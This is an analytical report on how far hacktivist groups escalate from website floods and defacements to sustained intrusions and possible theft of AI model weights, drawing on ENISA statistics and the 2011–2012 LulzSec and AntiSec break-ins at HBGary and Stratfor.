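# Whether hacktivists can escalate from disruption to data and model theft

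## What is hacktivism, and how does stealing data differ from disrupting a service?

Hacktivism is the use of computer hacking to advance a political or social cause. The word combines "hacking" and "activism", and *Hacktivism* (Gawel, 2024) traces its first use to Cult of the Dead Cow, an American hacker group, in 1996. Most hacktivists attack public websites in fairly simple ways, by making a site unreachable for a few hours or replacing its front page with a slogan. A few have broken into organisations, copied what they found and published it. Artificial intelligence companies now hold trained models, which such a group might want more than any email archive. Whether people who can take a website offline could also steal a trained model depends on what each kind of attack requires.

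Definitions of hacktivism vary, and United States law does not define it. Dorothy Denning's 1999 definition, quoted in the trade publication SecurityWeek, describes it as the convergence of hacking with activism, where hacking means any operation that exploits computers in unusual and often illegal ways. *Hacktivists* (2012) adopts a narrower definition by A. W. Samuel, which covers people who non-violently use illegal or legally ambiguous digital tools for political goals. The non-violence requirement would arguably exclude Predatory Sparrow, a pro-Israel group that attacked the industrial machinery of three Iranian steelmakers in June 2022, but *From Protest to Power Plant* (Derbyshire, Selck-Paulsson and colleagues, 2025) treats the group as hacktivist. For judging what a group could steal, it is enough to define a hacktivist as someone who attacks computer systems mainly to advance a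 political or ideological cause.

Hacktivists act for ideological reasons, whereas criminals break into computers for money and state spies do it to collect intelligence. ENISA (2026), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, attributed 57.3% of the incidents it recorded for 2025 to ideology, 29.3% to financial motives and 5.9% to state espionage. The agency gathered these 8,257 incidents mainly from open sources, according to Help Net Security's *Europe's technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (2026). This method picks up publicised attacks more readily than secret ones. People who flood websites often claim the attack, whereas espionage campaigns typically come to light between six months and more than four years later, according to the agency's previous annual review, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025). The 57.3% figure therefore probably overstates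 the ideological share of all hostile activity.

A single group can also fit more than one label. KillSec started as a pro-Russian hacktivist brand and in June 2024 launched a platform for ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Other groups are state-aligned hackers who pose as activists, which Boutemeur and colleagues call "faketivism." Their examples are Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, which they associate with the Russian state-linked group Sandworm, and CyberAv3ngers, which they link to Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

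This mixing of activists and states is fairly recent. When a group called Legion of the Underground declared war on Iraq and China in the late 1990s, Cult of the Dead Cow and Germany's Chaos Computer Club joined other hackers in condemning the declaration. Derbyshire and colleagues describe a second era, from the mid-2000s, in which groups such as Anonymous attacked both governments and corporations, and a third, visible since 2014, in which many groups take a state's side. As a result, when a self-described hacktivist group does something difficult, a state may have supplied the tools or done the work, in which case the attack is poor evidence of what volunteers could do alone.

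### Four steps from a public website to a guarded file

Escalation can mean more harm or deeper access, and one can increase without the other. Derbyshire and colleagues rank disruptive attacks by harm, from nuisance to loss of life, and place theft and spying on a separate, less escalatory branch. A crude attack can rank high on such a scale. In 2023, CyberAv3ngers defaced the control screens of industrial equipment, and one facility could not supply water to 180 customers for two days. For data theft, the more useful measure is how far into an organisation the attackers get and how long they can stay. This measure has roughly four steps, each with its own requirements.

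| Step | Skill | Time | Access | Secrecy | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding or defacing a public site | Low for a flood, somewhat higher for defacement | Minutes to days | None to internal systems | Only until the attack starts | A crowd, or control of many machines |
| Quick break-in | Moderate: one weakness is enough | Hours to days | One internal account or machine | Until the data is out | A few people, or one |
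| Sustained intrusion with exfiltration | High, and broader | Weeks or months | Several accounts and systems | Throughout | One disciplined person or a small team |
| Theft of a closely guarded asset | High, and fitted to one target | Months or longer | The few systems that can reach the asset | Throughout, against staff who expect this theft | Several specialisms, possibly help from inside |

A denial-of-service attack sends a service so many requests that it can no longer answer ordinary visitors. In a distributed attack (DDoS), the requests come from many computers at once. Activists sometimes do this through a virtual sit-in, in which a large group of people rapidly reloads the same page. *Hacktivists* explains that the participants use the site much as any visitor would, only far more often. They exploit no flaw, but they need a critical mass of willing people. Attackers who control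 a network of hijacked computers do not need these volunteers. The effects may be serious while they last. Gawel recounts that in April and May 2007 such attacks temporarily cut Estonians off from email and electronic banking. An attacker can flood a site without reading any of its internal files.

Defacement means changing what a website displays. In November 2012 a member of a group called Teamr00t defaced a Syrian government site to protest the country's loss of internet access. A defacer has to get into something, usually the machine or account that publishes the site, but an organisation may keep that machine well apart from its internal systems. Disruption consists of flooding and defacement, which make a service unavailable or change what it displays without taking data from inside.

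An intrusion is unauthorised access to an organisation's internal systems. In a quick break-in, such as the 2011 breach of the security firm HBGary, the attackers find a weakness, take what they can reach and leave. The weakness can be an ordinary one. In the year to June 2025, phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files) accounted for about 60% of the entry points that Boutemeur and colleagues observed, and software flaws for 21.3%. An entry point does not always lead to an intrusion. They could trace only 27% of the phishing cases to an intrusion, against nearly 70% of the cases that began with a software flaw. Attackers can often use a flaw that already has a fix, if the victim has not installed it. A zero-day, a software flaw that its maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed, is harder to obtain.

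Sustained intrusion means keeping and widening that access for weeks or months while the victim fails to remove the attacker. The intruders have to learn the layout of an unfamiliar network and obtain accounts with more rights than the first one. They then exfiltrate data, which means copying it out of the network, ideally without setting off an alarm. Stealing private data to publish it for political effect is called a hack-and-leak. A quick break-in can also end in a leak, so a published archive may prove that data was stolen without proving that the intrusion was sustained.

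Some habits of hacktivists make it harder for them to steal data. *An Adaptive Multi-Layered Honeynet Architecture for Threat Behavior Analysis via Deep Learning* (2025) describes hacktivist groups as loose networks of volunteers with varying skill levels. Extra volunteers add traffic when the goal is to flood a service, but in a secret operation each one is another person who may talk or make a mistake. Hacktivists also want an audience, and boasting on a public channel gives the victim a reason to look for an intrusion. These habits may help explain why Boutemeur and colleagues found hacktivists "only marginally" present in intrusions, which are mostly the work of criminals, followed by state-aligned groups.

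Attackers who want a closely guarded asset also can't choose an easy victim. They need every stage of the same attempt to work, whereas a group that breaks into whichever organisation has left a weakness open needs only one success among many attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack on any given organisation has a 5% chance of success. A group that tries 20 organisations then has about a 64% chance of getting into at least one. If the group instead wants one file behind five barriers, and has a 50% chance of passing each, its chance of passing all five is about 3%. Real barriers are not independent (one administrator's stolen password may open several), and a patient group can try again, so the true gap may well be smaller. Even so, a long list of past victims is weak evidence that a group could break into a specific target.

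Developers trying to protect AI models from theft have to guard against many kinds of attack. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, lists 38 methods in nine categories, including stolen passwords, compromised suppliers and bribery. Strong protection against one category does not protect against the others, and attackers need only one route, though they have to complete every step of it.

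### What model weights are, and why possession differs from use

An AI company's most important guarded asset is its model weights. A language model consists of a program that sets a fixed structure of calculations and an enormous list of numbers, called weights, used in those calculations. During training, computers run the model over huge amounts of text, compare its predictions with the words that came next, and adjust the weights in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions, the weights encode what the model has learned about subjects such as grammar, chemistry and programming.

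The finished file condenses nearly everything that was expensive to produce. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, though newer models have since overtaken both. A thief skips those costs and, by RAND's account, then needs only computing power to run the model and its architecture, the fixed structure of calculations, which the thief might infer from the weights themselves. In 2024 RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word), but a volunteer group would still have to rent or own enough specialised chips to load a very large model.

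Ordinary users never have access to the weights. They type a question into a website or an app, or connect their own software through an interface that the developer provides. The model runs on the developer's machines, and only the answer comes back. The developer can therefore block a request, keep a record of what people ask and close an account. None of these measures works on a copy running on somebody else's hardware. Developers also train their models to refuse certain requests, and a copy of the weights retains that training, but whoever holds the weights can train the model further and weaken the refusals.

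Someone who steals a customer's password can use the model, within the limits of that account, until the customer or the developer shuts the account down. Someone who steals the weights has a copy that no one can recall. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model of its time leaked irreversibly. Imitation falls somewhere between these two kinds of theft. A person with an account can collect large numbers of the model's answers and train another model on them. The result may resemble the original, but its weights are different and it may be weaker.

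Stealing a model's weights is only worthwhile if the developer keeps them private, since anyone can download the published weights of an open-weight model. The concern is therefore mainly with closed frontier models, those that match or exceed the most capable models at the time of their development. Their weights are somewhat easier to guard than other secrets, for two reasons. The files are very large, terabytes by RAND's estimate, whereas an engineer can memorize an architecture. Most work with a model also does not require unrestricted access to the weights, so a developer can give staff interfaces that run the model but make the weights hard to copy.

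### The same group against a website and against a file

A hacktivist group that objects to an AI company's military contracts might flood the company's chatbot website with traffic. To do this, the group needs the site's public address, enough traffic and an agreed time. Members can check the result in a browser, and they announce it immediately because they want publicity. If the company's filters absorb the traffic, the group has lost little and can try again the next day.

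The group then decides to copy the weights from the company's internal storage. It learned almost nothing useful for this from Monday's flood. It has to find out where the company keeps the file, which machines can read it, and which employees or automated accounts have permission to, none of which is available from a public address. It also needs a way into the internal network. RAND counts running code on a random company device as a success only if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. From there, the group would have to reach accounts with more rights while security staff watch for that kind of movement.

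A group trying to steal model weights may well come across data that is easier to steal, such as staff messages or customer records. Publishing that data would be enough for a hack-and-leak, but it would also reveal the intrusion. The group would therefore have to choose between publishing what it has and staying hidden to pursue weights it may never reach.

If the group reaches the model's weights, it still has to copy them out. A single terabyte takes about 22 hours to transfer at 100 megabits per second, and RAND judges that the size of frontier models makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. The group also needs somewhere to store the file and, if it wants to run the model as well as publish it, the hardware and people to do so. A failed theft could alert the company and close the only way in that the group had found, whereas a failed attempt to flood a service with traffic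 may waste only an evening.

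## How often do hacktivist groups go beyond disruption?

Most hacktivist attacks are attempts to flood a website with traffic (DDoS), and few involve data theft. ENISA's 2025 review (Boutemeur and colleagues) covers 4,875 incidents affecting organisations in the European Union between July 2024 and June 2025. Hacktivists accounted for 79% of them. Of these hacktivist incidents, 91.5% were DDoS attacks (about 3,500), 5.1% were claimed intrusions (about 200) and 3.4% were data breaches (about 130).

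Defacements make up at most 5.5% of the incidents in the review, because DDoS attacks (76.7%) and intrusions (17.8%) account for the rest. Hacktivists carried out almost all of the defacements, but the three hacktivist shares already add up to 100%, so the agency may have counted some defacements as claimed intrusions. In that case, the 5.1% would overstate how often hacktivists reach internal systems. Other datasets use different categories. EuRepoC (2026), a European database of cyber incidents, groups defacement with DDoS but separates hack-and-leaks from other data theft.

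Few of the DDoS attacks had any effect that a visitor would notice. ENISA's announcement of the 2025 review, *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups*, put the share of hacktivist incidents that disrupted a service at 2%, or about 77 incidents. Boutemeur and colleagues found slowdowns or outages in roughly 1.5% of the attacks by two of the busiest groups, Keymous+ and Mr Hamza. They found almost no confirmed outages from NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that claimed more attacks than any other. These figures may be too low, since few organisations announce brief slowdowns. But the targets don't seem very worried. Organisations in critical sectors described DDoS attacks to ENISA as "background noise", according to CursDeGuvernare's *Peste 57% din atacurile cibernetice din 2025 asupra entităților din UE*.

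These harmless floods make data theft look rarer. A group can add ten incidents to the total by claiming ten floods in an afternoon, while a two-month intrusion may add only one. Counting only attacks with some effect would leave about 130 data breaches (many of them unverified) and about 77 disruptions. The 3.4% share is therefore good evidence that hacktivists put most of their effort into floods, but weak evidence of how often their attempts to steal data succeed.

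The count of 130 breaches also doesn't show what proportion of groups can steal data, since anywhere from three groups to fifty could have carried them out. At least 88 groups claimed attacks on EU organisations during the year. Among the five most active, NoName057(16) made 63.1% of the claims, helped by a platform through which volunteers contribute traffic. A small team of intruders would make very few claims by comparison.

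### Did hacktivists move towards intrusion in 2025?

The 2026 edition of ENISA's review, which covers 2025, shows a much lower share of DDoS attacks. The table compares figures from that edition with those of Boutemeur and colleagues. The 2025 share of ideological incidents comes from CursDeGuvernare, and the other 2025 figures come from Help Net Security. The approximate numbers of attacks are calculated from the percentages.

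| All attackers, EU | July 2024 to June 2025 | January to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 4,875 | 8,257 |
| Hacktivist or ideological | 79% | 57.3% |
| DDoS | 76.7% (about 3,740) | 51.3% (about 4,240) |
| Intrusion or unauthorised access | 17.8% (about 870) | 39.5% (about 3,260) |

The number of DDoS attacks rose slightly, so their share fell only because ENISA recorded far more break-ins. Criminals probably account for much of that increase, since they dominated intrusions in the earlier review and CursDeGuvernare attributes 36% of the 2025 incidents to cybercrime. ENISA may also have changed what it collects or how it classifies break-ins. The two periods overlap by six months, so the table doesn't compare one year with the next.

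Hacktivists did something other than launch DDoS attacks in at least 10.5% of ideologically motivated incidents in 2025. Ideology motivated 57.3% of the year's recorded incidents, while DDoS attacks of every motive made up 51.3%. Even if every DDoS attack was ideological, the remaining 6% of recorded incidents, about 495, were ideological attacks of some other kind. In the earlier review, claimed intrusions and data breaches together made up 8.5% of hacktivist incidents.

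The 10.5% may include defacements and tampering with industrial equipment as well as data theft, so it isn't a theft rate. ENISA still attributes most hacktivist activity to low-impact DDoS attacks and considers the consequences of these campaigns very limited, according to ECO's *Mais de 57% dos ciberataques na União Europeia têm motivação ideológica* (2026).

### Short campaigns and opportunistic break-ins

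Many hacktivist campaigns are too short for a sustained intrusion. INDOHAXSEC TEAM attacked Belgian targets from 10 to 12 December 2024, around the time EU governments approved a payment to Ukraine. Another group, Fredens of Security, attacked targets in Italy, Germany, Denmark and Poland from 12 to 15 December, after announcements of aid to Ukraine. Boutemeur and colleagues found that both groups were active only for these operations. Much of this activity seems to be timed to news events, which suits flooding a site with traffic better than an intrusion that may take months to produce anything worth publishing.

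*Getting Bored of Cyberwar* (2022), a Cambridge-led study by Vu and co-authors, examines a similar pattern among low-level cybercrime actors, who carried out many of the defacements and denial-of-service attacks that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Their interest in the war faded, which suggests that most of the many people who join in when a conflict is in the news would not persist with a long operation.

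The study is much less informative about skilled intruders, who are a different population, because someone who spent the same months inside a ministry's network would not have appeared in a count of defaced websites. Two groups, the 1877 Team and TheMx0NDAY Team, also took part in the research and commented on a draft, but people carrying out a secret intrusion would have had good reason to refuse. A small number of intruders could therefore have carried on unnoticed while floods and defacements fell, and the large leaks from Russian organisations after 2022 suggest that some did.

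Some hacktivist attacks go beyond flooding a website with traffic but fall short of a sustained intrusion. In December 2025, the FBI, NSA and CISA (the American government's civilian cybersecurity agency) warned of such attacks on industrial control equipment in an advisory, *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* (2025). More than 20 other organisations joined them, according to NSA (2025). The advisory names Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, Z-Pentest, NoName057(16) and Sector16. These groups got into control devices through remote-access connections that the operators had left open to the internet with minimal security, according to the Virginia Department of Health's (2025) summary of the advisory.

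These attacks are real intrusions. An attacker who reaches a control panel can change settings on physical equipment, which no one can do by flooding the operator's website. But the attacker depends on finding a device that its owner has failed to protect, and often does not need the later steps of a sustained intrusion. The agencies judged the attacks less sophisticated and lower in impact than those of advanced persistent threat groups, which are well-resourced teams, often working for states, that specialise in long intrusions.

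The European record is similar. Boutemeur and colleagues list seven EU countries where the Z-Pentest alliance claimed to have reached energy and water equipment. Italy was the most frequent target of such attacks by hacktivists. The attacks reportedly had no significant effect on operations. Z-Pentest published videos of its members tampering with the controls, and the agency believes the aim was to make the threat look larger.

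Even some of these intermediate attacks may involve states. Cyber Army of Russia Reborn is one suspected case. Another is Infrastructure Destruction Squad, which appeared in June 2025 and reportedly built its own malware for industrial systems. Boutemeur and colleagues consider it realistic, though unproven, that Russian state-linked hackers are behind the group. Volunteers can carry out the simplest of these attacks, but custom industrial malware is weaker evidence of what volunteers can do because state-linked hackers may have built it.

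### Inflated claims and hidden intrusions

Two biases affect the count of hacktivist data thefts, and they push it in opposite directions.

Hacktivists have an incentive to claim thefts that never happened. A claim takes little effort to make and attracts attention immediately, while any correction comes days later. A group can also present an old leak as a new one, as FunkSec, a ransomware group, appears to have done with data from earlier hacktivist campaigns. Some claims don't come from the group they name. Boutemeur and colleagues report impersonations of NoName057(16) and a doubtful reappearance of Killmilk, a well-known pro-Russian hacker. All of this inflates the number of reported thefts.

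Some real intrusions are never counted. The victim may not notice or may say nothing, and the intruders may find nothing they want to publish. Nearly all the intrusions in the 2025 review involved stolen data. In 68.6%, the data appeared on criminal forums, and another 30.2% involved other copying of data or passwords. Intrusions that produced nothing are probably more common than these figures suggest, because outsiders are unlikely to hear about them.

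Analysts may also record an intrusion without recognising hacktivists as the culprits. According to ECO, the motive was unknown in just over 6% of 2025 incidents, or about 500 cases. ENISA identified the method of entry in only 5.2% of unauthorised-access incidents, according to Help Net Security. For the other 95% or so, the data can't show whether the intruder used a stolen password or something much harder to obtain. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how skilled hacktivists are, as well as to how often they go beyond disruption.

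The second bias is probably weaker for hacktivists than for spies, because a hack-and-leak has no political effect until someone publishes the data. Successful thefts by hacktivists should therefore tend to surface eventually, and the missing cases are more likely to be failures, abandoned attempts and intrusions still in progress. But hacktivists' claims have become somewhat harder to track. Telegram banned or took down more than 60 hacktivist-linked accounts and channels in the first quarter of 2025, and some groups moved to private rooms and other services where fewer analysts can see their posts.

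DDoS attacks would remain the usual hacktivist activity even if either bias were large. If half of the roughly 130 breaches in the 2025 review were false or recycled, the share of data theft among hacktivist incidents would fall from 3.4% to about 1.7%. If all of them were real and three more went unrecorded for each one, the share would rise to about 12%, and roughly five in six incidents would still be DDoS attacks. These rates of false and unrecorded breaches are only illustrations, as no one knows the true ones.

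ENISA counts only attacks on EU organisations, and the groups that attack them are largely pro-Russian or pro-Palestinian. Its figures exclude hacktivists who break into Russian or Iranian organisations, even though some of the largest leaks came from such targets. The European shares may therefore understate how often hacktivists worldwide steal data.

People study the well-known cases because the theft succeeded and the thieves published the results, sometimes with their own account of how they did it. These cases are good evidence that a small group can carry out a certain kind of theft at least once, against a victim with certain weaknesses. But nobody knows how many similar groups tried and failed, so the cases can't show how likely the next group is to succeed.

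### How to check a claimed data theft

A group that claims a theft usually posts a sample, and investigators can start by checking whether it looks authentic. Genuine internal records tend to have consistent formats and tedious details that a forger has little reason to invent. People named in the sample can confirm whether their entries are correct. But an authentic sample proves only that the group has those records, and it may have a few hundred while claiming millions.

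Dates are the next thing to check. If a group says it broke in last week but the newest record is three years old, the data probably came from an earlier breach or an abandoned backup. Recent dates are better evidence of a recent breach, but anyone can edit a date, so the investigator needs to compare them with events the group could not have known about from public sources.

Investigators then compare the data with older leaks. Suppose a group claims to have two million customer records and posts 1,000 as proof. If 950 of them match a leak from three years earlier, the group has most likely repackaged the old file. If none match, the theft may be new, though the records could also be made up or come from a leak the investigators haven't seen.

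Real data may also have come from somewhere other than the named victim. In May 2025 an attack on an outside service provider affected the data of 180,000 customers of BVG, Berlin's public transport operator. Someone holding that data could have shown genuine BVG records without entering BVG's network. This matters when judging a group's skill, because a supplier may be much easier to break into than the organisation it serves.

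Confirmation from the victim is usually the strongest evidence, since the organisation can compare the sample with its own files and look for traces of the intruder. An early denial is weak evidence that nothing was stolen, because the victim may need weeks to find out what happened and has a reputation to protect. A victim may confirm a breach without confirming every document in the published archive. Boutemeur and colleagues describe influence campaigns that circulated forged documents as leaks, and a dishonest group could add a few forgeries to a genuine collection.

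The victim's records may also show how long the intruders were inside. If the same account copied files over several weeks, that would be good evidence of a sustained intrusion. An archive whose newest files all date from one afternoon fits a quick break-in better, although an intruder might have waited months before copying anything.

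## How did LulzSec and AntiSec break into companies in 2011 and 2012?

LulzSec and AntiSec, two offshoots of the Anonymous movement, broke into dozens of organisations in 2011 and early 2012. Their thefts are easier to check than most because one of LulzSec's founders became an FBI informant and recorded his colleagues' conversations for months. The two best documented are the theft from HBGary Federal, a security firm, which took about a weekend, and the theft from Stratfor, a private intelligence firm, which took about three weeks.

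### HBGary Federal: a weekend in February 2011

Aaron Barr, a former US Navy signals intelligence officer (Salon, 2012), was the head of HBGary Federal, which sold digital tools to the American government. On 5 February 2011 the *Financial Times* reported Barr's claim that he had used social networking sites to identify the leaders of Anonymous. He planned to release his findings at a conference in San Francisco the following week, Krebs on Security (2011) reported. Evergreen State College's *How one man tracked down Anonymous* reproduces a private email in which he boasted that the hackers thought he had only a hierarchy of their chat-room aliases.

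Anonymous members first disrupted the company's network by flooding it with traffic, then broke in the next day, according to The Daily Beast (2011). In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Leading Member Of The International Cybercriminal Group “Lulzsec” Sentenced*, prosecutors attributed the break-in to Internet Feds, a small crew drawn from Anonymous.

The intruders started with the company's public website. A flaw in its software let them read the database behind it, which held scrambled versions of the site editors' passwords. Bojan Zdrnja explained in *HBGary hack* (2011) that the scrambling method was built for speed, so weak passwords were quick to recover. Barr had used the same password for his email and his Twitter account. Another executive, Ted Vera, had also reused a weak password, according to Jarib Rahman's student slides, *The Anonymous attack on HBGary* (2012). Vera's password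 let the intruders into another company machine, where they gained full control through a flaw whose fix had come out in October 2010.

Barr was also an administrator of the firm's email system, so his password gave the intruders access to his colleagues' mail, including that of Greg Hoglund, co-founder of the affiliated firm HBGary, Inc. They then posed as Hoglund in messages to an administrator of rootkit.com, a security research site Hoglund ran, and persuaded the administrator to give them control of it. A reader's comment below Zdrnja's article points out that the impostor had to ask what Hoglund's user name was.

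Zdrnja attributes the theft of the email backups to this deception. Hoglund, who was in a better position to know, told Krebs on Security that the intruders got into everything else through Barr's administrator rights. If he is right, deceiving the administrator only got them into Hoglund's separate website, and they would have had the email anyway.

By Sunday evening they had stolen tens of thousands of emails and documents and taken control of the company's website, Barr's Twitter account and rootkit.com, according to New America. Rahman dates the whole break-in to 5 and 6 February, though someone may have found the website flaw earlier. Counts of the stolen material vary. Scott Beale's *How a Security Expert’s Attempt To Track Down Anonymous Backfired* put the published emails at 60,000. The U.S. Attorney's Office's figure of 80,000 refers to user accounts and may include accounts registered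 on rootkit.com.

These weaknesses were common. Zdrnja noted that the website had a type of flaw that ranked first on a well-known industry list of web vulnerabilities for 2010. Bassill, a security consultant, wrote that he had seen the same password reuse at three clients within a year, and that all three already knew about it. He also defended the deceived administrator, arguing that people who keep systems running tend to trust a request that seems to come from inside the team.

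The weaknesses did so much damage because each one led to the next. If Barr had used a different password for his email, the intruders could still have rewritten the website, but they would have needed another way into his email. Hoglund said intruders very commonly break into an unimportant system and move from there to the ones they want. A company can lose its most sensitive files through a machine that holds nothing valuable if the same account also works on the system that stores those files.

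The contents of the emails did HBGary more lasting harm than an outage, which would have embarrassed the security company for a few days. Nate Anderson, in *The not-very-smart insecurity of security and intelligence experts*, used them to describe a chief executive under great pressure to bring in cash, who tracked clients and their wives on Facebook and suggested pressuring companies' critics to keep quiet. The firm had also proposed using fake documents against opponents of the US Chamber of Commerce and targeting the career of the journalist Glenn Greenwald, according to Crooks and Liars (2011), a partisan blog. Palantir, another data company, cut ties with HBGary and apologised, according to *Interesting Cyber Battle*, a forum post that cites The Tech Herald. The leak also harmed customers. One reader of Zdrnja's article found his contact details in the archive.

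### LulzSec's short campaign

After the publicity from HBGary and similar attacks, several members of Internet Feds formed LulzSec in May 2011. The group had six core members with complementary skills, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Government's Notice of Intent to Move Pursuant to Section 5K1.1(a)(1)-(5)* (2014), a memo on Hector Monsegur's sentencing. Monsegur, a New Yorker known online as Sabu, looked for flaws in code. Ryan Ackroyd (Kayla) specialised in manipulating people into giving up passwords and other information. Mustafa Al-Bassam (T-Flow) decided what the others should do next, Jake Davis (Topiary) wrote public statements, and someone known as AVUnit supplied servers. Darren Martyn (Pwnsauce) did some of the same work as Monsegur and Ackroyd.

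LulzSec lasted only weeks, and AntiSec had succeeded it by early July. In that time LulzSec stole data on about 100,000 users of Sony Pictures' website and about 200,000 users of the website of Bethesda Softworks, a video game company. It also attacked the American broadcaster PBS in retaliation for a documentary. The prosecutors described the targeting as indiscriminate. A journalist had once given Internet Feds his login for the Tribune Company, a media firm, hoping the group would invite him to its private chats. Monsegur confirmed that the login could give access to the company's entire system.

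In June 2011 a newcomer, Jeremy Hammond, offered LulzSec documents that he had stolen from Arizona's Department of Public Safety. Hammond was an activist from Chicago who had already served a prison sentence for hacking. LulzSec published the documents on 23 June with police officers' home addresses and phone numbers, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Government's Memorandum of Law with Respect to Sentencing* (2013). The group's six members had trouble agreeing on its purpose, and Davis later told the BBC that the theft had gone "way too far".

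### Stratfor: three weeks in December 2011

Stratfor, based in Texas, sold analysis to companies, government agencies and other subscribers. The timeline below draws on the prosecutors' sentencing memo, FBI agent Milan Patel's sworn statement from March 2012 in *Sealed Complaint*, and the chat logs behind The Daily Dot's 2014 investigation, *How an FBI informant orchestrated the Stratfor hack*.

| Date | Event |
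|---|---|
| 4 December 2011 | A hacker known as Hyrriiya tells Monsegur that he has broken into Stratfor |
| 5 December | Monsegur tells Hammond about the company |
| 6 December | Hyrriiya shares his access with AntiSec, and fraudulent charges on stolen cards begin |
| 14 December | Hammond announces that he has complete access to the network |
| 19 December | The group is copying Stratfor's email |
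| 24 December | Hammond defaces the website and deletes the data on the company's servers |
| 25 to 29 December | AntiSec publishes card numbers and customer records in stages |
| 6 January 2012 | Customers receive a fake email from a Stratfor executive, with stolen data attached |

The Stratfor intrusion was sustained but short. Intruders had some access for at least 20 days and complete access for about ten. Hyrriiya had reached only a database, and Hammond took nine days to widen that access, including an eight-hour session after his colleagues had left. On 19 December he avoided connecting to one of the machines because it was business hours at Stratfor, according to chats in Patel's statement.

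AntiSec took at least 200 gigabytes of data from Stratfor, including employees' emails, internal financial data, records of about 860,000 subscribers or clients, and about 60,000 credit card numbers that Stratfor had stored unencrypted. The group overstated the number of cards, claiming 75,000, while Patel found nearly 60,000 in the published files.

Stratfor's website stayed offline for about six weeks. Fraudulent charges on the stolen cards came to at least $700,000. In an internal memo obtained by The Daily Dot, Stratfor put the total cost of the attack at about $3.78 million, mostly in lost subscription income. Stratfor still existed in 2014, so the U.S. Attorney's Office exaggerated when it wrote that the deletion effectively destroyed the company.

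The email was much harder to handle than the card numbers. There were about 200 gigabytes of it, and one member told Hammond he didn't know how they would manage it. A week later the archive was faulty and the group was short of servers with enough space. Hammond thought hardly anyone would download a file that large, so the members discussed putting the emails on a website and giving journalists the address. Hammond was still unpacking the emails on 11 January. WikiLeaks eventually released over five million of them, according to The World (2016).

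A frontier model's weights would be several times larger than the data stolen from Stratfor. Storage and bandwidth are much cheaper than they were in 2011, but thieves would still have to keep a very large file somewhere that doesn't identify them. AntiSec failed to do this because it stored much of the Stratfor data on a server in New York that Monsegur had provided at the FBI's direction. Patel believed the group also used other servers, and the FBI's control of one copy did not prevent publication.

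Hammond pleaded guilty in May 2013 to one count of conspiracy. He admitted eight other intrusions, including one into the FBI's Virtual Academy, and agreed to pay up to $2.5 million in restitution, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Guilty Plea Of Jeremy Hammond*. In November Judge Loretta Preska sentenced him to ten years in prison, the office announced in *Jeremy Hammond Sentenced To 10 Years In Prison*. This was the maximum for the offence. Hammond described his actions as civil disobedience. Preska said he had "hacked into websites he disagreed with politically", according to Katersky (2013).

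### How an informant ended the campaign

FBI agents came to Monsegur's home on 7 June 2011, weeks after he helped form LulzSec. He confessed, agreed to cooperate and was back online within hours. The speed mattered because LulzSec planned to destroy evidence and disband if a member disappeared for too long, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's sentencing memo. AntiSec emerged that same month, so the FBI probably watched it for most or all of its existence.

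Monsegur spent the following months persuading his colleagues to send him records of their past attacks. Investigators later found the same files on the members' computers, which tied the aliases to real people. British courts sentenced Ackroyd to 30 months and Davis to 24, and gave Al-Bassam a suspended sentence. Martyn received probation and a fine in Ireland. Preska sentenced Monsegur to the seven months he had already served. The prosecutors' account lists convictions for all of the six core members except AVUnit. Prosecutors also credited Monsegur with helping the FBI stop or limit at least 300 attacks, but they were asking the judge for leniency and had a reason to choose a generous figure.

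Hammond revealed his identity mostly in conversation. Under various aliases he mentioned the 2004 Republican convention in New York, time in federal prison, his probation and a habit of eating discarded food. Patel matched these details to Hammond, and agents began watching his home in Chicago. Hammond used Tor, a network that hides where a person is connecting from, but the agents could identify him without breaking it because his alias went offline when he left the house and came back when he returned.

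They arrested him on 5 March 2012, while he was logged into the network of Panda Security, a security company. Two days later, unknown people defaced Panda's website in retaliation. The U.S. Attorney's Office said they were probably associates with whom he had shared his access. After the arrests, the remaining supporters could still cause disruption, at least where someone more skilled had already found a way in.

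### Did the FBI steer Hammond to Stratfor?

Hammond says he had never heard of Stratfor until Monsegur, the informant, mentioned it. Prosecutors agreed in their 2013 memo that he first learned of the company from Monsegur on 5 December. Logs obtained by The Daily Dot show that Monsegur also called the breach "perfect" for AntiSec, sent Hammond stolen card details without being asked, and invited Hyrriiya into the group's private chat room.

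Sources disagree about how much this introduction explains. The Daily Dot concluded that Monsegur, the informant, had "instigated and orchestrated" the attack with the FBI's full knowledge, although it could not establish whether the FBI had told him to. The U.S. Attorney's Office had argued that Monsegur was gathering evidence, and that controlling the New York server let the FBI warn credit card companies. It also pointed out that Hyrriiya could not get full control of Stratfor's network, but Hammond could. About 20 minutes after the introduction, Hammond said that Hyrriiya seemed to need help breaking into the servers.

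Hammond's other attacks support the government's view that he was willing. He had brought the Arizona documents to LulzSec himself, and his laptop contained evidence of many attacks the FBI had not known about. Hanni Fakhoury, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told The Daily Dot that entrapment would depend on whether the FBI had tricked Hammond into the attack. The reporters saw no sign that it had.

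The FBI's failure to stop the attack is harder to defend. According to Stratfor's chairman, the bureau told the company about the breach in early December but asked it not to alert its subscribers. The intruders kept their access until 24 December. Michael German, a former FBI agent then at the American Civil Liberties Union, thought the bureau seemed more interested in increasing the potential charges than in protecting victims.

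Hammond also alleged that the government used him to collect weaknesses in foreign governments' websites. Prosecutors called this baseless and said the FBI had informed those governments after his arrest. Some of the weaknesses may therefore have stayed open for months, which is equally consistent with Hammond's theory and with the FBI delaying its warnings to protect an investigation.

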